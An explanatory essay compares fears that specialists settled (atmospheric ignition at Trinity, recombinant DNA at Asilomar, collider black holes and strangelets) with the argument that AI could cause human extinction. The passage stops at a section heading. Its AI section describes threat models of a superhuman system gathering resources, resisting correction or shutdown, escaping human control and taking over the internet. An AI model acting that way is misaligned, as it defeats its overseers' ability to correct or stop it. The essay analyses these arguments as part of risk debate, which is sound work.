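# Past catastrophe fears that specialists settled, and whether AI risk is the same kind of case

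## Which past fears of catastrophe are compared with AI risk, and why?

Several times since 1942, someone has made a plausible argument that a new technology might destroy the world or start a deadly plague, and specialists have then examined the argument and found little or no danger. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) regularly cite three of these cases: the fears that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, that experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms) would produce new epidemics, and that particle colliders would create black holes that swallow the Earth. Some people who build AI now say it could cause human extinction. Those who doubt them cite the old cases as a reason to stay calm, while many who agree with them see the same history as a reason to worry.

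### The three cases

In 1942, Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the first atomic bomb, asked whether the heat of the explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air and kill everything on the Earth's surface. Wartime secrecy kept this fear from the public until many years later. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and other colleagues worked through the physics and concluded that such a reaction could not keep itself going. The first test, code-named Trinity, went ahead in July 1945. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a late 2023 AI Impacts essay that compares such episodes with AI, reports some dispute about how sure the physicists were. Bethe later called igniting the atmosphere impossible, whereas Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, reportedly spoke of very small odds.

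Biologists also warned about the dangers of their own work. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, combined bacterial DNA with DNA from a virus linked to cancer and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues who feared that the altered bacteria could escape from the laboratory persuaded him to stop. In 1974 Berg chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that asked researchers to suspend certain experiments, and they did. The following year about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under strict rules but not the most dangerous experiments. Over the following decades, as the experiments went on without disaster, the authorities loosened many of the rules. Rogers (2023), who covered the meeting as a journalist, writes in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before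 AI* that there has been no genetic engineering disaster in the half-century since.

Fears about particle colliders came mostly from people outside particle physics. In 1999, press reports alarmed members of the public by suggesting that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which was about to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might create tiny black holes. The laboratory's director convened a committee of physicists, who reported that a catastrophe was very unlikely. The fear returned in 2008 with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the physicists who reviewed it found no danger. Both machines then ran for years without the feared effects.

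### What it takes to settle a fear

A fear is *settled* when specialists agree about it for reasons that others can check and that later evidence has not overturned. All three cases meet this definition, although the biologists took years to agree and had little theory to help them. The dispute over sending messages into space, also on AI Impacts' list, does not meet it. People who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have argued since about 2005 over whether such messages might attract hostile attention, and their conferences in 2010 and 2015 ended without agreement.

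A *specialist* is someone whose training and work have taught them about the mechanism in dispute, not only about the technology's uses. On atmospheric ignition, a physicist who can work out how fast very hot air loses energy is a specialist, but a bomber pilot isn't. *General reasoning* is argument from premises that any careful, well-read person can weigh without training in the field. Specialists use it too. Erwin Chargaff, who opposed recombinant DNA research, was a distinguished biochemist, but no one needs biochemistry to make or judge his complaint that it was brash to disturb a natural order that had lasted for millions of years.

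Popular accounts of the settled cases tend to merge three claims: that the fear was false, that specialists showed it to be false, and that only specialists could have shown it. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had not shown that recombinant DNA was safe. Berg said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks but “had no data as a basis for deciding”. So the fear may have been false before anyone could know that it was. The collider case raises doubt about the third claim. Physicists answered that fear partly by pointing out that cosmic rays have always bombarded the Moon, and the Moon is still there. A careful outsider can follow that argument, though it probably took a physicist to think of it and to check that the comparison was fair.

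Retellings can also misstate what specialists showed and when. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and emerging technology, told the Trinity story as if the reassuring calculations came only after the test. In that version the physicists gambled and were lucky, and Matheny concluded that with technologies such as AI “we should do better”. According to other accounts, the decisive work was done years before the test. The confusion may have arisen because the physicists' written report dates from 1946.

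### The argument about AI

The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts with companies trying to build AI systems more capable than people at almost everything. They may succeed, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intended, so it may pursue others. Whatever its goals are, the system is more likely to achieve them if it gathers resources and nobody shuts it down or changes its goals, so it may well resist correction. It would be better than the people trying to stop it at planning and most other skills that decide such a contest. The system could then cause human extinction without malice, by taking the resources people need to live.

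Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect intelligent machines to take control. The idea's present defenders mean its conclusion literally. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from September 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the most likely outcome is “literally everyone on the planet dying”. Soares has also long argued that a system might understand perfectly well what its makers value and still not prefer it, which is the step in the argument that readers often find strangest.

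The argument above concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them, rather than deliberate misuse. Many AI researchers worry more about people who use AI to wipe out their enemies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times report by Broad and Metz, describes how people could lose control gradually, as companies give AI systems more autonomy and connect them to power grids, stock markets and weapons, until a system resists when they try to switch it off.

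This reasoning is general, so a reader can follow the steps and look for the weak one without knowing how any AI system works inside. That is a large part of why people compare AI risk with the earlier cases.

### Two opposite lessons

One lesson from the settled cases is that armchair arguments for catastrophe fail when people with detailed knowledge examine them, so the argument about AI will probably fail too. In Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015), Brian Gallagher asked whether AI might simply be causing the anxiety that every radical new technology does, and he retold the recombinant DNA story as an earlier example. Chargaff and a fellow biochemist, Liebe Cavalieri, had wanted the research banned. They finished, in Gallagher's words, “conclusively on the wrong side of history”, while Berg won a Nobel Prize.

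In his next sentence, however, Gallagher contradicts this by crediting the biologists' extreme care with preventing the disaster that Chargaff and Cavalieri predicted. If care prevented a plague, the critics were right about the danger and the case supports precaution with AI. It supports calm only if the experiments would have been harmless anyway. Gallagher seems to have seen some merit in both readings, since he went on to list safety lapses at American government laboratories in 2014 and to present Soares's views at length.

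Rogers is similarly calm, but for a different reason. Genetics turned out to be far more complicated than anyone at Asilomar expected, and he thinks AI may too, which would give people time to consider their options. But he assumes that an AI system could cause extinction only if it were conscious. The argument above doesn't assume this, so the difficulty of building a conscious system doesn't weaken it.

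By September 2026 the atmospheric case was being used in a similar way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. In Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a commentator answered that AI needs the discipline of 1942, when physicists took a frightening hypothesis seriously and tested it with calculations. The commentator objects that once human extinction enters a risk calculation, almost any measure to avoid it seems justified, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. This use of the precedent is more careful than Gallagher's because the commentator asks for better evidence from people who fear AI without predicting that their fear will turn out false.

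Some specialists have begun to examine particular ways AI could cause human extinction. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a lethal virus requires the right sequence, temperature and environment, and that an attempt is more likely to fail than succeed. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that safeguards in the command systems prevent AI at present from causing nuclear weapons to be used, though they added that this could change if AI becomes part of the decision chain. These are good objections to the routes they address, but they are weaker objections to the general argument for AI risk, which does not specify a route. Judgements about what is hard for people or present systems also may not apply to a system much more capable than either.

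Defenders of the argument admit that this vagueness is a problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, considers a claim unscientific if nobody could prove or disprove it. Teller's fear, by contrast, was specific enough for Bethe to check by calculation.

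A related dismissal is based on where the fear comes from. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS, traces the alarm about AI partly to decades of post-1945 films about science out of control. Those films may well explain why the idea comes so easily to people, but they don't settle whether it is true.

The word "armchair" also fits some of these cases better than others. It describes the collider fears fairly well, but Teller and Berg were specialists worried about their own work, and many people who warn about AI build it for a living. A public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" supports developing the ability to slow AI development. When the internet user akrolsmir (2026) copied its signatures, under the same title, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed.

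The opposite lesson is that the settled cases can't reassure anyone about AI, because the reassurance came from examining the danger, and AI hasn't had that examination. Physicists had a calculation before the Trinity test, but nobody has one for AI. AI Impacts argued in 2023 that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, that the theory of intelligence lacks the foundations nuclear physics had, and that data are scarce because no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans. In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students asked AI companies to calculate a “Compton constant”, the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, News Sniffer's copy of a Guardian report.

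Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, drew a bleaker lesson from the same history in a comment he attached to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July 2026. He wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite “all of the oxygen in the atmosphere” and ran the test anyway, and he feared that an arms race with China would push governments and companies into similar risks. Deseret News (2026) printed the remark, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the comparison. Zhao may be right about the race, but this precedent doesn't really support him, because the reaction that worried the physicists involved nitrogen, and they had judged it impossible, or very nearly so, before they went ahead. Other comparisons of AI with the bomb, which War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* describes as “now ubiquitous”, mostly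 concern national competition and the control of weapons, and have little to do with the ignition fear.

The commentator of September 2026 and Tegmark both admire the 1942 calculation, but they disagree about who should provide similar evidence about AI. The commentator asks for it from those who warn of catastrophe, while Tegmark asks for it from those who build the systems. We can't settle this disagreement by looking at the 1942 case, because the people who raised the fear, the people who could check it and the people building the bomb all worked on the same project.

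Specialists and generalist forecasters give very different odds of extinction from AI, and The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that the AI experts are more pessimistic. In the settled cases, the specialists were reassuring. A reader may have learned from those cases both to trust specialists and to expect good news from them, but these lessons conflict for AI, so it matters which one the reader applies.

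## How did physicists rule out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere?

Edward Teller asked his question in July 1942 in Berkeley, California, where Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a handful of theoretical physicists to plan an atomic bomb. Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski were there, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was already thinking about fusion, the joining of light nuclei. He hoped the heat of an atomic bomb would start fusion in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. If that worked, the same heat might also start fusion in the nitrogen in the air.

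### From the first objection to the Trinity test

Bethe took up the problem at once. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled asking whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. Each nucleus has seven protons, so the two repel each other strongly and rarely fuse unless they are moving very fast. Bethe found the reaction “incredibly unlikely” and thought he had soon convinced Teller.

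Oppenheimer had meanwhile taken the worry to Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory and was the leading expert on how very hot gas cools by giving off radiation. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Compton drove Oppenheimer to a lakeside holiday home in Michigan to talk. In Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Oppenheimer feared that a bomb could ignite the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air. They concluded that they needed more experiments.

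Physicists got some of the measurements they needed. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher credits secret work at the University of Notre Dame's particle accelerator with confirming Compton's estimates of how fast the fireball would lose energy. Wiescher works at Notre Dame, and he had to piece together some of the classified results from later publications. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think physicists couldn't yet call ignition impossible when the bomb was ready.

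Bethe remembered it differently. Teller had given the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, and Bethe told Horgan that Konopinski's detailed calculations had settled it before the Trinity test. On the day of the test, Bethe worried only that a component he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe described as a joke to relieve the tension. But James Conant, a chemist who helped run American wartime research, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he had expected, he first thought the atmosphere had ignited.

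*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), often cited as the calculation that cleared the Trinity test, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Konopinski and Teller, who wrote it with Cloyd Marvin, apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which remains unpublished. The only version others can check therefore came after the test, and the physicists' confidence may have grown by then. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions about Trinity had involved longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.

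### Energy gained and energy lost

A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses heat. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same test to air. They focused on the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, because nitrogen makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen. They worried most about the reaction that produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which together carry off 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Burning a molecule of ordinary fuel releases only a few electronvolts.

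Where the physicists had no measurement, they chose the most dangerous value they could defend. A calculation that does this at every uncertain step and still finds no catastrophe is a *worst-case bound*. They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, although other outcomes release less, and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. They set the cross section, the effective target area one nucleus presents to another, at about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). This is roughly the size of the nuclei themselves, so in effect any two nuclei that touched would fuse. In one version they even kept this value for slow nuclei, which would nearly always bounce apart.

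The energy gained each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is then

½ × N × σ × v × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which nuclei approach each other and Q is the energy per fusion. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Physicists often give very high temperatures in units of energy, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature v is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, or 6 per cent of the speed of light, and the gain comes to about 1.3 million MeV per second.

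The energy losses come mainly from electrons. A fast particle shares its energy most easily with particles of similar mass, so the products of fusion heat other nuclei first and the electrons more slowly. Electrons that swerve past nuclei give off X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung, and the X-rays carry energy away because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated how hot the electrons would get by balancing the energy they gained from the nuclei against the energy they radiated.

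Energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. But the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and was only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. A nucleus at that temperature would gain 1.3 million MeV per second and lose about 2.1 million. They called this “disquieting”. The margin is thin given that nobody had measured one of the main inputs, but they had deliberately overestimated that input, which makes the thin margin less worrying.

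### Could a bomb make the air hot enough?

They also asked what it would take to reach 10 MeV. Heating a small pocket of air wouldn't be enough, because the alpha particles would escape before giving up their energy. An alpha particle from this reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of roughly that radius.

Heating such a sphere to a temperature of 10 MeV would take the energy from fissioning about 1.2 million kilograms of plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned little more than one kilogram. The sphere has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres and, with 5 × 10¹⁹ nuclei of all kinds in each cubic centimetre, contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At 10 MeV the average nucleus has one and a half times that much kinetic energy, or 15 MeV, so heating all of them takes about 6 × 10³² MeV. Complete fission of a kilogram of plutonium releases about 5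 × 10²⁶ MeV.

That figure assumes all the bomb's energy goes into heating the nuclei. Heating the electrons too would raise it by roughly half. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that a fission bomb loses most of its energy as radiation and that at most 1 per cent would be available for heating the nuclei, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million kilograms.

The heating calculation leaves a smaller safety margin for hydrogen bombs, which lose less of their energy as radiation. The result also depends on which fragments the fusion produces. If two nitrogen nuclei turn into carbon and oxygen, the fragments stop sooner, and heating a sphere of about 7 metres would be enough. That would take the energy of about two tonnes of fissioned material, or some 40 megatons of TNT, and the Soviet Union exploded a bigger bomb than that in 1961. However, this reaction releases less energy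 than the one that produces magnesium, so the energy losses exceed the gains by more. The heating calculation alone therefore couldn't have ruled out ignition by every future bomb, and the case against ignition had to rest mainly on the comparison of losses with gains.

Another effect, Compton scattering, strengthens that comparison. X-rays leaving a large mass of very hot air collide with electrons and, on average, take energy from them. This happens more often in a larger burning region, so a spreading reaction would cool itself before it crossed much of the atmosphere. For this reason, the three physicists wrote in their summary that a chain reaction in air was impossible, even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

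They were more cautious at the end of the report, where they allowed for a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might keep itself going. Even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres, they added, might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they wanted more work on the question because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The report was secret, so they had no public to reassure, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has compared it favourably with a later collider safety review.

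### Bridgman's complaint

By early 1946 the US Navy was preparing Operation Crossroads, a series of nuclear tests in the Pacific that included an underwater explosion. Water is about a thousand times denser than air and full of hydrogen, so the question of ignition arose again, this time about the ocean. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who specialised in high pressures, wrote to Bethe about it that March. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what happens far outside known conditions. He added that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of so large a catastrophe looked very weak.

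Bridgman feared that the public might turn against science altogether if it later learned how flimsy the evidence had been. He didn't really expect the oceans to explode. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but it isn't clear that anyone changed anything because of it. It may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their argument that summer, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

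The public did get an answer from a specialist, Bethe (1946), who addressed the fears about air and water in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that same month and called the concern “very well taken”. By 1991 he was calling the same idea “absolute nonsense”. Wiescher recounts that William Blandy, the admiral in charge of the tests, promised that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas or destroy gravity and that he was not “an atomic playboy”. Blandy was right about the sea and gravity, but he gave someone with Bridgman's worry no explanation of why the bomb would not have these effects.

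Nuclear physicists in the weapons programme took the missing measurement seriously because the untested assumption about nitrogen mattered more for the hydrogen bombs they were planning, which would release up to a thousand times as much energy as the Trinity bomb. A new cyclotron, a kind of particle accelerator, began work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 1952, and a young physicist named Alexander Zucker used it to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told him directly why the government wanted to know. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so their guess was cautious, as they intended.

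### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story doesn't come from LA-602. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had turned out to be more than about three in one million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which appears to be a slip.)

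In 1976 Bethe wrote that Buck had “completely misunderstood” Compton, and that ignition was never a matter of probabilities because it was “simply impossible”. He later told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying after others stopped because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones.

Bethe is probably right that nobody calculated such a probability. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated how much faster air loses energy than gains it, and a ratio of 1.6 can't be turned into odds without also estimating how wrong the inputs might be. Compton could still have named three in a million as the highest risk he would accept, and Buck could have mistaken that limit for a calculated result.

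But “simply impossible” is also stronger than what the physicists could have justified in 1945. Although later evidence supports the claim, Bethe's first finding, by his own account, was that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. LA-602 still left open the possibility that its analysis had missed a mechanism, and weapons physicists did sometimes miss one. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, for example, overlooked a reaction that more than doubled its yield.

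### Dudley's article and the answer to it

In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the fear in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He repeated Buck's number and asked for someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. His field was radiation in medicine rather than fusion.

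Roger Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, answered within weeks in a letter to the government. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, was rude about Dudley's grasp of physics but supplied the computer calculation. His staff simulated a bomb that released 375 megatons in a fraction of a microsecond. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse five times more readily than their size would suggest, and that their cross section stays large even when they move slowly. The air cooled by radiation almost at once, and the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. For the sea, they simulated a 500-megaton explosion in water with more than a hundred times the real amount of deuterium, and the reactions added 0.006 per cent to the bomb's energy.

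Batzel's letter also addresses part of the reservation at the end of LA-602. A physicist named J. Rand McNally had proposed a less simple kind of burning, a chain reaction in which the particles released by one fusion trigger others. By then experimenters had measured the cross sections of the key reactions, and they were more than ten times too small to sustain such a chain, even in air that was hot enough. Batzel also gave an argument that doesn't depend on cross sections. If all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused and the energy then reached equilibrium, more than 99 per cent of it would be in radiation, and the temperature would be less than 0.0015 MeV, thousands of times cooler than the 10 MeV at which the safety margin in LA-602 became thin.

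Dudley conceded some points in a second letter but raised new possibilities, including the fusion of ordinary hydrogen in the ocean. The *Bulletin*'s editor closed the exchange by pointing out that ordinary hydrogen fuses only at temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun. A doubter can usually think of another mechanism, and someone who knows the physics then has to spend time on it.

In 1979, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, worked out in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* what air or water would have to be like for a nuclear explosion to spread through it without limit. They concluded that the Earth's atmosphere and oceans could not sustain such an explosion “under any circumstances”. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as ours could, but igniting it would take about 20 million megatons, or 400,000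 times the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded. Their reassurance about the Earth is more convincing because the same method showed that an explosion could spread without limit through that hypothetical ocean.

### What an outsider could have worked out

An intelligent outsider in 1942 could have seen that the answer depended on whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. They could also have insisted on overestimating every danger, since you don't need nuclear physics to understand a worst-case bound. Given the figures, they could have calculated the heating of the 57-metre sphere using only multiplication and division.

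After the war, there was also an argument that anyone could follow. Weapons designers spent years trying to make deuterium burn, and Bethe told Horgan that this proved very difficult even with an atomic bomb to ignite it. If fusion is so hard to start on purpose in the best fuel available, it is unlikely to start by accident in air. This argument was only possible after specialists had tried and failed, and it is weaker than the calculation because a very large mass of fuel can retain heat in ways that a bomb cannot.

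The outsider could not have supplied the figures. Slow neutrons can strike some nuclei as if those nuclei were hundreds of times their actual size, and only someone who understands why will know that fast nitrogen nuclei can't do the same and that 2 barns is therefore a cautious guess. General reasoning also could not have shown that, at 10 MeV, electrons would carry energy away 1.6 times as fast as fusion released it. If the ratio had been 0.6, the conclusion would have been the opposite, though the outline of the argument would have looked the same to someone without the numbers.

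The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs is poor evidence that a nuclear bomb can't ignite the atmosphere. The impact released around 120 million megatons, far more than any bomb, and the atmosphere is still here. An outsider who didn't know some physics might therefore have taken it as a *natural precedent*, meaning evidence that the feared process has already happened in nature without the feared result. But fusion depends on temperature much more than on total energy, and an impact spreads its energy through an enormous mass of rock and air, which never gets nearly as hot as the inside of a bomb.

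Bridgman was about as well equipped as any outsider to check the nuclear physics, but he didn't try. He judged how the insiders justified the risk, which he was able to do, and he had a point, because the government kept their full argument secret. Wiescher and Langanke say that the government declassified LA-602 in 1979, but Batzel's 1975 letter lists the report as declassified in February 1973. Even if the earlier date is right, outside physicists had to wait nearly 28 years after Trinity to check the calculation line by line.

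## How did physicists answer the fear of black holes at particle colliders?

The physicists who answered the collider fears published their reasoning before the machines started. This let critics examine it in detail, and some found real gaps.

Walter Wagner began the dispute in July 1999 with a letter to *Scientific American* about black holes at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven. Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist, wrote a reply meant to calm that fear. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he then added, apparently as an afterthought, that the collisions might produce strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster “not plausible”, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how reporters besieged the laboratory with questions. The laboratory director's four-member committee, which included Wilczek, reviewed every disaster anyone had suggested.

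### Strangelets at Brookhaven

Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of smaller particles, up quarks and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, which are heavier. Two identical quarks can't occupy the same state, so when many are packed together, some must take higher-energy states. Adding a third kind of quark makes more low-energy states available, which might lower the total energy despite the strange quarks' extra mass. If so, strange matter would be more stable than ordinary matter. Ordinary nuclei would still not turn into it by themselves, because dozens of their quarks would have to change into strange quarks at once.

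The danger depends on the strangelet's electric charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, collect a cloud of electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever it landed in. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, described how this might compress the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius and cause an explosion like a supernova.

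The Brookhaven committee published its work as Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They argued that a strangelet could destroy the Earth only if four things were all true:

- Strange matter is stable without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star.
- Lumps small enough for a collider to make last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter.
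- The most stable form of strange matter has a negative charge.
- Collisions between gold nuclei can produce such lumps.

Physicists thought each of these conditions unlikely. Searches had found no stable strange matter, and surface effects should make small lumps less stable than large ones. Because strange quarks are heavy, strange matter should contain slightly too few of them to be neutral, leaving it positively charged. Making a strangelet in such hot collisions would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

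The committee put a number on the last point. In earlier experiments, each extra proton or neutron had made a clump about 50 times less likely to form, and the committee estimated that each strange quark would make it another five times less likely. A dangerous strangelet might have the mass of 20 protons and contain 22 strange quarks. The committee started from a clump of two, which forms in roughly every collision. Adding 18 more particles and 22 strange quarks gives 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or about one strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. They expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one dangerous strangelet would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, because it extrapolates far beyond anything experimenters had measured, but it could be too low by a factor of a billion billion and still be reassuring.

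The committee dealt with the black holes in Wagner's letter in a few lines. They assumed a collision's energy was squeezed into a space far smaller than a nucleus and calculated that gravity there would be 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form a black hole. (Their own inputs give about 10⁻³³, so their figure overstated gravity's strength.) They also considered whether a collision could push empty space into a state of lower energy, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. For this they relied on Piet Hut and Martin Rees's 1983 count of natural collisions. Iron nuclei have collided at RHIC's energies about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe that could have affected us, which puts the chance of RHIC causing the change below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

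### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

For strangelets, the committee looked for similar evidence on the Moon. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include iron nuclei, and the Moon has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to block them. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there at or above the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has not become strange matter. Those energies are far below RHIC's, but the committee expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. After allowing for strangelets that would break up before they came to rest, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of a disaster over RHIC's lifetime below one in 50 billion. But the bound depends heavily on which collisions are counted. The same method gives no useful limit if it counts only gold nuclei striking iron at RHIC's full energy, because those collisions are much rarer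 on the Moon.

Dar and colleagues, who worked independently at CERN, were more worried about the strangelet's speed. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could form almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so any strangelet it makes would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break apart when it hit another nucleus. The Moon could therefore have survived even if slow strangelets are deadly.

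Physicists considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. If p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, ten billion years of these cosmic-ray collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would start with about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. If each contaminated star eventually exploded, a galaxy of 25 billion stars would lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and they would have noticed an additional 2.5 of a new kind over the same period. So p must be less than 10⁻¹⁹.

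Dar and colleagues' bound puts the risk below two in a billion per year at 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year. They concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That wording was unfortunate, because at the highest risk their bound allows, a disaster would be more likely than not in that time.

Their argument had a gap too. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, would decay harmlessly in space but could come to rest in a laboratory wall and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues described this gap in a revised version of their review and thanked Wagner and others for correspondence about it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) found further gaps in both bounds.

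Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no purely observational limit was completely satisfactory. They replied that finding an exception to a limit doesn't make a strangelet any more likely, and that anyone willing to assume arbitrarily bad physics can escape any limit. Their confidence rested on the theory of how strangelets would form, and they treated the Moon and the stars as supporting evidence. This is reasonable, but outsiders can follow an argument about the Moon much more easily than one about quarks.

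Later measurements supported the committee. RHIC's collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees, and the particles' speeds were spread at least as widely as the Moon argument had assumed. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) used these results to argue that CERN's new Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets.

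### Why the LHC might make black holes

The reassurance about black holes held up less well. Jaffe and colleagues had assumed that gravity between particles is as weak as Einstein's theory implies, and they called accelerators that could overcome this “a pipe dream”. By then, other theorists were already proposing that gravity only seems weak because it spreads into extra dimensions of space too small to have been noticed. At distances shorter than the size of those dimensions, gravity would strengthen much faster as two particles approached. With D dimensions in total, counting time as one, the force grows as 1/r^(D−2), which is 1/r² in four dimensions but 1/r⁴ in six. Gravity could then become strong enough at the LHC's energies to make microscopic black holes. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008), which objected to the collider, noted a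 2001 prediction that it would make up to one per second.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises physicists for adopting another safety argument each time new theory undermined the last one. It calls their 1999 assurances substantially mistaken, though it doesn't claim that the LHC is dangerous. The criticism of their confidence is fair. But a replacement argument isn't necessarily worse, and the 2008 arguments no longer depended on gravity being weak.

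In March 2008 Wagner and another opponent of the LHC asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider. The court dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the physics. Opponents in Europe also failed to get an injunction. These rulings are therefore not evidence that the collider was safe.

### Evaporation and cosmic rays

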